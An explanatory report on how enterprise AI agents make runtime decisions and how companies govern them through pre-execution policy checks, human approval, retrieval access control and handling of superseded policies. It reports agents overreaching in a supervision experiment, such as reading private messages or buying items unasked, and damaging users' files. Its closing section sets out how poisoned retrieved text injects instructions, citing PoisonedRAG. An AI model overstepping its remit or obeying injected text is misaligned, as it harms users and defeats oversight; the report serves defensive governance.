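# Runtime decisions made by AI agents in enterprises

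## What an AI agent decides while it runs

An AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and uses tools to carry out a task. Companies use agents to work on customer service, insurance claims, expense reports and software. Older business software also acts on other systems, but it follows a sequence that a programmer set in advance. A plain chatbot answers a question and stops. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes applications that contain a language model but don't let it control the workflow. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* similarly defines agents as systems that work out for themselves how to achieve what the user wants.

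A runtime decision is an agent's choice of its next step and of what that step contains. The runtime decisions that concern a company most are what the agent reads, which system it calls, what it reveals and which other agent it brings in. The agent usually acts before anyone has reviewed its decision. Writers on the subject disagree about whether this means a company must practice execution-time governance, which is applying its rules to each runtime decision after the agent chooses a step and before the step takes effect.

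### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, so it cannot open a database or move money by itself. A second program, the harness, carries out such actions when the model's output calls for them, and the two take turns. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, the coding agent Bolin works on at OpenAI.

1. The harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model has before it when it chooses the next step. At the start this means standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request.
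2. The model responds with either a final answer or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to another program, such as a database or a payments API (an API is an interface through which one program sends requests to another).
3. The harness runs the call.
4. The harness adds the result to the context and queries the model again.

The cycle ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of calls before then. Nobody sets the order of the calls in advance, and the same agent may take different steps the next time it runs the same task. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) calls the ordered record of these steps the execution path, and describes each step by its type, input and output.

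The software adds every result to the context, so a document the agent read at its second step can still influence what it does at its ninth. When the context approaches its maximum length, the software replaces the older parts with a summary. Anthropic's *Agent loop*, documentation for developers who build on Claude, warns that instructions from early in a conversation may be lost. Developers who want a rule to last put it in a file that the software includes with every request.

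A company can put code between the model's request for a tool call and the harness's execution of it. In Anthropic's development kit, the model picks the tool, and the developer's settings determine whether the call runs. A developer can also attach a hook, a piece of code that runs at a fixed point in the loop. Anthropic gives the examples of blocking dangerous commands with a hook before the call and keeping an audit log with a hook after it. If a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's result, then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

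### Four kinds of decision in one refund

Suppose a customer tells a retailer's support agent that her coffee machine arrived broken and she wants her €180 back. The agent searches the company's policy library for the refund terms and looks up her order. It asks an outside vendor's agent whether the claim looks fraudulent. It then calls the payments API to send €180 and emails the customer to tell her. The agent chose to check for fraud before sending the payment. Nothing in the loop itself requires that sequence, so on another run the agent might send the payment first.

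To read the policy and the order, the support agent makes a retrieval choice, deciding what to search for, where to search, and which results to add to its context. The payment is an API call, a tool call that makes another system act. Data exposure occurs whenever the agent passes information to a person or machine, and the email is the clearest example here. The agent delegates the fraud check, which means it hands the task, with some information and authority, to another agent that chooses its own steps.

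OpenAI's guide sorts an agent's tools into data tools, which fetch information; action tools, which change records or send messages; and orchestration tools, which are other agents. These match retrieval, API calls and delegation fairly closely. Exposure has no matching tool type because any call with a free-text field can send data, such as a customer's address, outside the company.

Retrieval governs which data enters the agent's context, while exposure governs which data leaves it. When the support agent opens the order record, the customer's address and purchase history enter the context, but nobody outside the company learns anything. Those details leave only if the agent writes them into a later message. Some steps involve both retrieval and exposure. If the agent searches the public web for the customer's name together with "refund fraud", the search brings pages into the context and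 also reveals to the search company whom the retailer suspects.

An API call and a delegation to another agent can look identical in a log. In OpenAI's development kit, a handoff to another agent is a type of tool, so the model requests it in much the same format as a database query. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP*, a page about Agent2Agent (a protocol for contact between agents) and the Model Context Protocol (its counterpart for tools), describes tools as predictable programs with structured inputs and outputs, and agents as systems that reason, plan and keep track of a longer exchange. The payments API runs fixed code that takes an order number and an amount and makes a transfer. The vendor's fraud agent decides what to consult and may call several internal tools along the way, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out about remote agents in general. According to the foundation, a caller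 using Agent2Agent, in this case the retailer, cannot see the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan, and gets only a card that describes the agent, a task ID and the states through which the task passes.

Delegating a task nearly always exposes information too, because the other agent needs something to work on. OpenAI's kit transfers the latest conversation state with a handoff. If the support agent handed over the fraud check that way, the vendor would receive whatever the customer had typed, relevant or not.

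Mechanically, then, all five steps of the refund can be tool calls. The kinds describe what is at stake in each.

| Step | Kinds of decision | Something nobody knew before the agent proposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Search the policy library | Retrieval choice | The search terms |
| Look up the order | Retrieval choice | Whether the order number the agent picked belongs to this customer |
| Ask the vendor's agent for a fraud check | Delegation, data exposure | Which customer details the request contains |
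| Pay €180 | API call, data exposure | The amount and the destination account |
| Email the customer | API call, data exposure | The wording and the address |

### When a rule is written and when it is applied

Suppose the retailer decided in January that any refund above €150 needs a manager's approval. In October the agent proposes a refund of €180. A small program in the harness compares the amount in the proposed call with the €150 limit and holds the payment for a manager. A company can practise execution-time governance entirely with rules it wrote long ago, provided the harness applies them at execution.

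The comparison in the harness is a policy check: the evaluation of a proposed step against a rule, ending in permission, restriction, referral to a person or refusal. Kaptein and colleagues give such checks a mathematical form. Each policy *j* is a function

π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

whose value is the probability that the proposed step would violate the policy. *A* identifies the agent, *P_i* is the path so far, *s\** is the proposed step, and *Σ* is a record that the company keeps across all its agents. The retailer's rule returns 1 when *s\** is a payment above €150 and *P_i* contains no approval, and 0 otherwise. *Σ* would come into play if a second agent, working through the customer's emails, had already refunded the same order. The function must be deterministic, on their account, so that an auditor can run it again later on the same inputs and get the same result.

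The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so its formula is not evidence that such checks work, but it does show which facts a rule needs. Three of the paper's eight example policies can run before a task starts because they concern only the agent: whether its definition still matches the registered version, whether its documentation is complete, and whether the time is within permitted hours. The hours check is a doubtful fit, since a task that starts a minute before closing time passes and then continues after hours. The other five policies need the path, the proposed step or the shared record.

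Because the step has not run yet, *s\** contains its type and input but never its output. The missing output hardly matters for a payment, but it matters a good deal for a search, because a check on the search terms cannot cover the text that comes back. The retailer would need another check at the point where results enter the context.

Older controls apply before or after an agent decides what to do at runtime. Before deployment, a company can review and test the agent, write its instructions and grant its permissions. Ideally it follows the principle of least privilege and grants only the permissions that the agent's present task needs. The company sets these permissions in advance, and a program enforces them at every call. But Kaptein and colleagues point out that most implementations check only which agent is calling and what type of call it proposes. A support agent with access to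 the payments API could then send €18 or €18,000. Instructions in the context make a forbidden step less likely, but they can't block it if the model proposes it anyway.

A user can also approve an agent's whole plan after the agent is deployed but before it carries the plan out. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that lets the user review, edit and approve the intended actions together. Anthropic introduced this mode because users sometimes tune out repeated requests for permission. In the refund example, a manager would approve "look up the order, run the fraud check, pay" without knowing what the fraud check will find.

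Logs and audits can reveal a violation and raise an alarm, but only after the step has run. A company has to rely on them alone when it can get logs from a third party's agent but cannot intercept the agent's steps. The retailer can expect at most this from its fraud vendor unless the contract provides for more.

Some controls are hard to classify as either preventing a breach or only reporting it. By default, OpenAI's kit runs its guardrails (automatic checks) at the same time as the agent and raises an error if one finds a breach. The error can prevent an action, such as a payment, only if the guardrail finishes before the agent acts. Otherwise, it just reports the breach soon after it happens.

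### The argument for a check before execution

The case for execution-time governance has three premises.

1. Whether a step is acceptable depends on facts that exist only when the agent proposes it.
2. Approval given earlier cannot take those facts into account.
3. Later review cannot undo the effect.

So the check must come between proposal and execution.

The refund amount, the destination account and the vendor's answer are not known until the task is running, so a committee that approved the agent beforehand could not have considered them. An auditor who later finds a wrong payment can ask for the money back but cannot undo an email the customer has already read.

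O'Reilly's Radar article on governance inside the system takes this view. It traces the failure of older controls to their assumptions. Reviews before deployment work only if someone can foresee the decision paths, static policies only if behaviour is predictable, and audits only if an investigator can reconstruct intent from outputs. The article proposes separating execution (inference, retrieval, memory updates, tool calls) from authority (policy evaluation, permissions, intervention), and having the authority supervise the execution continuously. Its example is also a support agent. The company updates its policy documents, but some of the new versions reach the search index late, so for months the agent's decisions reflect outdated rules, although no single action breaks a rule outright. When an audit flags a problem, the logs show what the agent did but not which documents influenced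 its decisions.

That article calls for a system that can pause or redirect the agent, but it explicitly favors feedback over gatekeeping, which is a looser control than ruling on each step. *Governing AI that actually listens*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, is closer to the three premises. It describes executable rules that travel with the system and a software layer that, at the moment of decision, checks current conditions and allows, blocks or escalates the action.

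O'Reilly also published the opposing case. *Fast paths and slow paths* accepts that agents need governance while they run, but rejects the idea that every step should wait for it, because delays add up over a long loop, false alarms block harmless work, and the checking system becomes a single point of failure. It recommends that most steps run within limits that the company has authorised in advance and can withdraw. The agent should have to wait only when a step crosses a trust boundary or is an irreversible action, meaning one whose effect nobody can undo at acceptable cost. This mainly challenges the second premise, since an authorised limit is a form of earlier approval. Under this approach, the agent can search the policy library without a separate verdict but needs one before it emails the customer.

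## How many decisions agents make and how many a person reviews

When a step must be approved or rejected before it runs, a person is the obvious choice to decide. Whether people can do that job depends on how many steps agents take and how many of those anyone reviews now. Agents are often said to make thousands of decisions a day without human involvement. That number is realistic for a company with a busy agent but far too high for a single task. The claim that no human is involved is harder to test than the number.

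### Tens of calls in a task, thousands in a company

Tool calls are the easiest decisions to count because the harness can log each one. *TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers 252,557 sessions gathered over six weeks from two deployed agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw. People use OpenClaw mainly for messages, scheduling, retrieval and automation. The average Claude Code session contained 52.4 tool calls and 5.8 messages from a person, or about nine calls per message. The average OpenClaw session contained 22.2 tool calls and 3.3 messages from a person, or about seven calls per message.

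Most of those sessions ran on Doubao models, but Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives nearly the same ratio for about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, with around 10 actions per prompt and sometimes more than 100. A novice's prompt typically set off about five actions and an expert's about twelve, so experts, who are best placed to judge a single step, gave the fewest instructions per step. The study excludes non-interactive use, in which a script starts the agent, though Anthropic calls this a substantial share of activity.

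The number of tool calls per session is similar in at least one setting outside software engineering. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) reports 5,816 tool calls in 153 sessions from a workshop for biology curators, or about 38 a session.

One session produces tens of calls, and a company reaches thousands by running many sessions. The retailer's refund takes five calls, so 400 refund requests a day produce 2,000 calls.

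Counting calls can exaggerate how much an agent decides alone. Anthropic also had a model list the meaningful decisions in each coding session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take) but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. An unreviewed call often serves a goal that a person chose, but the call itself can still do harm, such as sending money to the wrong account.

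### How often a person appears to be involved

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) comes closest to measuring how many agent decisions a person reviews. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, through which other companies' software uses Claude. Claude then classified each call based on the call itself, its instructions and its conversation history. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

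Taken at face value, the 73% figure means that no person is involved in 27% of calls. For a company whose agents make 10,000 calls a day, that would be 2,700 calls, enough to support the claim.

The true share with no human involved could be higher. When the researchers checked Claude's classifications by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no human was involved, but it sometimes found a human where there was none. They therefore treat their estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. In customer service, for example, the transcript is full of a human's words, but the customer with the broken coffee machine reviews nothing on the retailer's behalf. The estimates can also miss human involvement, since a company may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic cannot see.

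The study also examined each call in isolation, because Anthropic cannot reliably link API requests into sessions. It therefore cannot tell whether the person present at one call saw the next. The data come from a single provider, and some of the calls were probably security tests rather than real work. Nearly half of the calls were in software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

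That mix matters most for the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions. The study's example of such an action is an email to a customer. A coding agent may edit files all day without sending one, but the retailer's agent sends one in every refund, which is one call in five. A company that used the 0.8% to plan its customer service controls would underestimate the share of irreversible actions by a factor of 25.

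Human involvement was also lower on complex tasks, where a reviewer would have the most to catch. It appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests two reasons: approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who give the agent more freedom.

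People who build agents for companies describe tighter control. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use, and 20 case studies conducted between April and November 2025. Of the 60 practitioners who answered the question about steps, 68% said their agent runs at most 10 steps before a human intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the agent worked within a structured workflow. One such agent, which handles insurance approvals, always looks up coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks in that order, and can make its own choices only within each stage.

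A ten-step limit is tight for a coding agent, but the support agent could complete a refund in five steps, before anyone had to look. A low step limit therefore doesn't mean that a person sees the consequential step. The sample probably skews towards the researchers' professional networks, and Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of prevalence. Their data are also almost a year old.

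Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, found similar caution among 16 practitioners at 12 companies that use AI in software engineering. They placed each company on a scale from 0 (employees using tools on their own initiative) to 5 (agents that monitor and repair software autonomously). Seven companies were at level 1, where the company provides AI assistants. Four were at level 2, where agents are responsible for bounded tasks such as code review, and one was at level 3, where several agents divide subtasks under human direction. Every level 2 company required at least that a person verify the output, and one company in a safety-regulated field required two people for code review. Participants trusted human review more than any automated test, because tests could find faults in the code but not establish that it did what the company intended.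 But the paper also identifies human review as a bottleneck that gets worse as agents produce more.

These findings are compatible with Anthropic's because the interviews concern what companies have formally built into their workflows, while the API data include whatever anyone runs.

### What a human in the loop does

A person "in the loop" can have several jobs. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft. They found that these developers set limits before the agent starts, plan the work with it, watch it as it runs, and review the result afterwards.

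A manager who approves each step of the refund gets five requests and can stop any of them. If she instead watches the agent's activity on a screen, she can interrupt it only if she spots the wrong account number in the moment before the payment goes out. If she reviews finished cases, she reads the email after it has reached the customer. Reviewing the final output prevents harm only when that output is a proposal. In one case that Pan and colleagues studied, the agent recommends an action on a running system and an engineer carries it out, so the review happens before the action takes effect.

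Step-by-step review is one of the less common ways to supervise an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, who could choose several answers. Of these, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect the agent, 52.3% check the result at the end, and 50.5% set constraints in advance. Only 30.8% review changes step by step, fewer than the 40.2% who let the agent run with little active monitoring. Figures such as Anthropic's 73%, which counts a human in the loop "in some way", do not separate managers who approve a payment from those who read about it afterwards.

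### How people handle approval requests

By default, Claude Code has asked for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. Users tend to tune out these requests, a tendency that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls "approval fatigue."

Many users turn off approval requests. In the Anthropic autonomy study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the stretch of work between the agent's start and its next stop). Anthropic interprets this as experienced users replacing approval with monitoring, and says effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters.

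That reading is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that people are monitoring for safety. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and the next, at 17%, was that Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. People also interrupted only 9% of turns, leaving 91% uninterrupted. This is less risky in coding, where a developer can usually test the result before releasing it, than when an agent emails a customer and nobody can check the message before it goes out.

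Users who see the requests nearly always accept them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97%, and Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too, so a high rate does not by itself show carelessness. A more informative figure is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. They evidently do object when a request concerns a whole approach, though they may reject a plan more because of design preferences than because of worry about risk.

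Anthropic tested whether people notice danger by having a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

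Anthropic published these numbers to justify replacing manual approval with that classifier, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk. For both reasons, a retailer's own staff would probably do somewhat better, but neither obviously explains the decline over a session.

Human reviewers did better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach. They reviewed only 18 requests, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a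 third of them. A reviewer of real agent traffic sees a long run of harmless requests with an occasional bad one, which is closer to the conditions in Anthropic's test.

Another group in the experiment set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask" rather than deciding in advance, and when the agent asked, they approved 66.8% of the overreach. Yan found that this group blocked less overreach than the people who were asked to approve every action.

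The wording of an approval request may matter as much as the reviewer's stamina. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt gave too little information because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains. A manager at the retailer could judge "send €180 to an account this customer has never used" much more easily than "call payments API with these parameters".

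Practitioners' self-reports suggest more careful review than the experiments do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee objected that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time.

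Newer defaults require less approval by a person. In August, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed altogether. That month it also began making the classifier the default on individual and team plans, but initially left it optional for enterprise customers.

### The hours that full review would take

Suppose the retailer nevertheless wants a person to approve every call. The hours needed each day are

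hours = calls per day × seconds per review ÷ 3,600

Reviewing 10,000 calls at 30 seconds each would take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people could finish in eight hours of doing nothing else. Both inputs are illustrative. The 10,000 calls correspond to 2,000 five-step refunds, and 30 seconds is a guess at how long it takes to compare a proposed payment with an order. For comparison, Yan reports that participants who approved all 18 actions took 142 seconds in total, or just under eight seconds per action.

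| What a person reviews | Reviews per day | Seconds each | Hours per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every call | 10,000 | 30 | 83.3 |
| Every call, at the pace in Yan's experiment | 10,000 | 7.9 | 21.9 |
| Only the email in each refund | 2,000 | 30 | 16.7 |
| Only 0.8% of calls, the irreversible share in Anthropic's sample | 80 | 30 | 0.7 |

The faster pace cuts the work by almost three quarters, but at that pace Yan's participants let through 40% of the overreach. The scenario in the last row isn't feasible for this retailer, whose agent sends 2,000 emails a day.

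Labor is a bigger obstacle here than delay. Five 30-second reviews add two and a half minutes to a refund if a reviewer is always free, and 66% of the deployed agents in the survey by Pan and colleagues can take minutes or longer to respond. The retailer could accept the delay and still not want to employ ten people to do the reviews.

Ten people would also be too few if their attention fades as it did among Anthropic's testers. The retailer would need more than 200 reviewers to keep each one below 50 requests a day, and the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) concludes that sending more steps to a reviewer who is getting tired can make oversight less safe, so a company that relies on human approval has to choose which steps a person should see.

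## Retrieval choices

What an agent reads shapes its later steps, so exempting its searches from human approval carries a risk. A retailer that can't have people approve every tool call might start with that exemption, because looking up the refund policy moves no money and sends nothing to the customer. But if the agent reads the wrong policy and decides to pay €180 as a result, a check that compares the payment with a limit won't detect the mistake.

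### The choices inside a search

Agents usually read company documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds passages related to a request and adds them to the model's context. The company cuts its documents into chunks, and a second model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. A search converts the query into an embedding and returns the chunks whose embeddings are most similar to it.

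In the simplest version, a programmer fixes almost everything in advance. The software uses the customer's message as the query, fetches five chunks from the policy library and calls the model once to write an answer. In agentic retrieval, the agent makes these choices itself and can revise them after it sees the results. For the refund, it decides:

- whether to search at all, or rely on what the model learned about refunds in training
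- which source to use, such as the policy library, the order database, old support tickets or the web
- what to type, since "broken appliance refund" and "coffee machine return" may bring up different documents
- how many results to take
- which results to open in full
- when it has read enough.

An agent that searches in steps can use one result to guide the next search. Once it has looked up a customer's order, for example, it knows the purchase date and can look for the terms that applied on that day. A single search on the customer's message can't do that unless the message includes the date.

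Most of the delay comes from calling the model. *Securing the Agent* (Arceo and Narsing, 2026) reports about 0.28 seconds for a search and, in a separate test, 3 to 7 seconds for a call to a commercially hosted model. On those figures, a fixed search followed by one answer takes roughly 3 to 7 seconds. An agent that searches six times calls the model seven times, once to request each search and once to answer, which takes 21 to 49 seconds plus less than two seconds of searching. The customer may accept that wait, but each extra search also adds a chance of retrieving something that shouldn't be there.

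### Reading another customer's records

Search software ranks text by how well it matches the query. Whether the person asking is allowed to see the text plays no part in the ranking. If another customer once complained about the same coffee machine, that customer's support ticket will rank high. Arceo and Narsing call this the relevance-authorization gap and write the condition that a secure search has to meet as

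{d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ ∧ P(u, d) = permit}

A document should reach the model only if its match with the query exceeds some threshold and the access policy permits the user to read it.

It matters who *u* is. Arceo and Narsing point out that agents often call tools with their own credentials, and the retailer's agent needs credentials that open every customer's orders because any customer may write in. If the database checks only the agent's identity, it will return any order the agent requests. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) proposes that the model should not choose whose data to retrieve. The agent's database tool has no parameter for the tenant (a client whose data shares a system with other clients' data), and the server confines the caller to the tenants that its credential covers. The paper tests this on a commercial property-management database. Three of its checks on access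 grants failed, but only because the server refused the requests with an unexpected error code. The retailer's harness could similarly fill in the customer number from the customer's login, so that the agent cannot supply anyone else's.

Once the system knows who is asking, it can apply the permission rule after the search or before it. Late filtering works like this:

1. The database ranks all the chunks, whoever owns them, and returns the nearest 25.
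2. A program outside the database looks up whether the customer may read each one.
3. The program drops the forbidden chunks and passes up to five of the others to the model.

Early filtering reverses the order:

1. The harness attaches the customer's identity to the query.
2. The database excludes every chunk she may not read.
3. The database ranks the remaining chunks and returns the nearest five.

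A company can also keep a separate collection for each group of readers, so that a search can't reach another group's collection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) rates separate collections as the strongest isolation, though they multiply storage and complexity. It rates late filtering as the easiest to build but the weakest, because the database has already returned the forbidden chunk and only one filter keeps it from the model. Its running example uses an early filter followed by a late one, and keeps the most restricted documents in a separate collection.

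Published leakage rates without early protection range from 0.2% to 100% across three experiments, largely because the experiments count different events. Two come from original papers, and the third, by Namboothiri, appears in *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems.

| Experiment | What counts as a leak | Weaker arrangement | Stronger arrangement |
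|---|---|---|---|
| Arceo and Narsing | A probe returns at least one chunk belonging to another tenant | No permission check: 98–100% | Check before the search and filter after it: 0% |
| Budigi and Sirigiri | A query returns another tenant's document | Late filter with simulated bugs: 0.2% | Condition inside the database query: 0% |
| Namboothiri, as reported by Liu and colleagues | The search fetches a chunk the user may not read | Search first, check later: 86.1% | Authorization first: 0% |

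The 86.1% figure covers forbidden chunks that the search fetched. Late filtering fetches such chunks by design, and a working filter would then remove them. The same experiment also found restricted keywords in the answers, at rates of 41.3% and 29.5%, so some of the forbidden text evidently reached the model. Those lower rates are closer to what a customer would notice.

The 0.2% comes from *Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026), which ran 1,000 queries against a simulated late filter with bugs typical of application code. Two queries leaked, but that rate reflects how many bugs the simulation contained, so it is weak evidence of how often real systems leak. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to zero to row-level security, a rule attached to a table that the database automatically applies to every query. But the query printed in the paper uses an ordinary condition that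 the application has to include each time. A developer who can forget to filter the results can also forget that condition, so a company that wants the stronger guarantee should attach the rule to the table.

Arceo and Narsing tested 300 documents belonging to three invented tenants, using 300 probes in which, for example, a finance user asked for engineering documents. They found no leaks, even though the main experiment's storage engine can't filter during a search. The system instead checked access to the document store before the search and filtered individual chunks afterwards. The late filter alone also leaked nothing in their tests, since it had no bugs, but it lost useful results. When other tenants' chunks fill the 25 search results, few or none of the customer's own remain after filtering. The share of relevant chunks among the first five results fell from 100% in a collection of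 100 chunks to 10% at 1,000 and 0.2% at 50,000. The share fell in exact inverse proportion to the collection's size, which looks like a product of the synthetic data, so companies shouldn't expect the same figures. A decline is still plausible, and an agent that finds nothing may search again or answer from the model's general knowledge.

Checking first was not slow in either experiment. In Arceo and Narsing's system, the full check added about 19 milliseconds, most of it spent contacting the login server. In Budigi and Sirigiri's benchmark, the query with tenant and category conditions built in took 0.46 milliseconds, while searching first and merging the results later took 1.77.

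Early filtering still needs accurate labels. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of a claims officer who may read claim 4471 because it is in her queue, but not claim 4472. If a manager moves 4471 to a colleague at noon, the officer should lose access then, and a company that stores permissions with the chunks has to update every chunk of that claim. A company can instead keep permissions in a separate service such as OpenFGA, which an application updates as part of its normal work and checks when someone searches. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which defenses for one type of search remained vulnerable when 5% to 10% of the labels were wrong.

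Tests of access control also tend to simulate limited attackers. Of the 118 studies in that survey, 51 allowed the attacker only one query, and 11 let the attacker adapt over several. An agent that rewrites its query after every poor result is closer to the adaptive case, even when there is no attacker.

### Letting a model decide who may read

Labels take a lot of work to maintain, so some developers have a language model decide whether to allow access instead. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025), in *ARBITER*, built a system in which a model reads a description of the user's role and decides whether to allow the question and later the answer. They tested it on 603 spell descriptions from the game *Dungeons & Dragons*, where a wizard may read about some spells and a cleric about others. The test had 389 questions, 261 of which the system was supposed to block.

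The best version of ARBITER was right 85% of the time, compared with 91% for a static filter that matched the user's role against each document's tags. The paper calls this close, but accuracy counts wrongly refusing a question and wrongly answering one as equally bad. For a retailer worried about one customer reading another's records, wrongly answering is the more serious error. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that ARBITER let through about two dozen of the 261 forbidden questions, while the static filter let through about five. Each wrongly refused more than 30 legitimate questions.

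The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the static filter. Some of its errors occurred because the answering model already knew the game from training and described a spell without retrieving anything. A model is unlikely to know a retailer's order records from training. ARBITER, however, used small models that ran on local hardware and had at most 14 billion parameters, and today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes.

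When every order has a customer number, the retailer doesn't need a model to identify whose order it is. A model's judgment is more useful where there are no labels to match, such as in a folder of old emails, but its performance there still depends on how the question is phrased. Liu and colleagues describe a filter meant to stop confidential questions from reaching outside models. It caught 99% of those that named the project and 74% of those that didn't.

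### Superseded and conflicting documents

An agent can retrieve the wrong document even when it has permission to read it. Suppose the retailer used to refund goods immediately if the customer reported damage within 60 days of purchase. On 1 September it shortened the period to 30 days, after which it offers a repair first. The library holds both versions, and their wording is almost identical. Their embeddings are therefore almost identical too, so the search has little basis for ranking the new version higher. If the agent reads the old version, it may immediately refund €180 to a customer who should have been offered a repair first. Every permission check still passes, and so does the payment check if a manager approves the amount without asking which policy the agent used.

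Choosing the right version is harder if purchases keep the terms in force on the day of sale. If a customer bought her machine on 20 August and writes on 7 October, 48 days later, the old version still applies and entitles her to an immediate refund. Nobody can tell which version to use until the agent has looked up the order. This supports the claim that some of the relevant facts exist only at execution, and shows why "always use the latest document" is not a safe rule.

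Some staleness has a technical cause. Many systems keep documents in one database and embeddings in another, so a search just after an edit may use the old embedding. Budigi and Sirigiri measured this gap at 3.54 milliseconds on average and closed it by storing both in one database and updating them in a single transaction, so that either both changes take effect or neither does. A gap that short is harmless for a refund policy, but in the O'Reilly example described earlier, revised policies reached the search index so late that an agent followed outdated rules for months. A single transaction would prevent that kind of delay between the document and its embedding, but it can't help if nobody uploads the new policy or marks the old one as withdrawn.

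The example query in *Beyond Similarity Search* accepts only documents updated within the last 60 days. That may be sensible for compliance news, but in a policy library it would exclude a refund policy that has been valid and unchanged for two years, and admit yesterday's unapproved draft. The retailer needs to record when each policy version took effect, when it lapsed and what replaced it. A program can then compare those dates with the order date before the text enters the context, so no model has to judge which version applies.

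Without such fields, the agent may retrieve both versions and have to choose between them. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 135 works on attacks and defenses, including several ways to handle disagreement between passages. One method is to accept whatever a consistent majority of the passages support. That makes sense if an attacker controls only a few of them, but passages stating a superseded policy tend to outnumber those stating the current one. The old 60-day period may still appear in a help page, three email templates and dozens of past support tickets, while the new period appears once. Another method is to give more weight to credible sources, which doesn't help when the same legal department wrote both versions.

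The customer can add another conflict by insisting that the website promised 60 days. *LLMs Trust Humans More*, a paper included in the survey, studies cases where what the user says contradicts what the system retrieved. Its title indicates that models tend to believe the user. A support agent with that tendency would be too ready to accept a customer's account of the rules.

Text can also go out of date after the agent has read it. Arceo and Narsing note that long conversations carry earlier results forward without checking the policy again. If the customer returns to the chat two days later, the context may still contain the old order status, policy version and permissions. They propose checking authorization at every turn. The harness could check versions in the same way, provided it tracks where each passage came from.

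### Retrieved text that acts as an instruction

Prompt injection occurs when a model wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. This can happen because the model receives the company's rules, the customer's request and the contents of a retrieved document as one continuous sequence of text. Developers can label the parts, but the labels are also text, and which parts the model follows depends on learned behavior that sometimes fails. A database doesn't have this weakness when a program passes it a customer's name strictly as data, because it never runs the name as a command.

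An attacker who uses this route doesn't need access to the model or to the conversation. As Xu and colleagues describe it, the attacker only has to influence what the system retrieves:

1. The attacker writes text somewhere the agent might look. Customers can already do this through reviews, delivery notes and support tickets.
2. The text matches a likely query well enough for the search to return it.
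3. The harness adds it to the context along with the legitimate results.
4. The model follows it, and the agent's next tool call serves the attacker.

The attack fails if any of these steps fails. Attackers can make their text more likely to rank highly by writing it to suit the queries they expect. In PoisonedRAG, an experiment described in the survey, the attacker knew the questions in advance and added five passages for each. On a standard set of search questions, the system gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. The attack relied on both ranking and false information, and needed no access to the user's prompt. A forged page stating that the retailer sends refunds to whatever account the customer names could work in the same way, and it would contain no obvious command for a filter to find.

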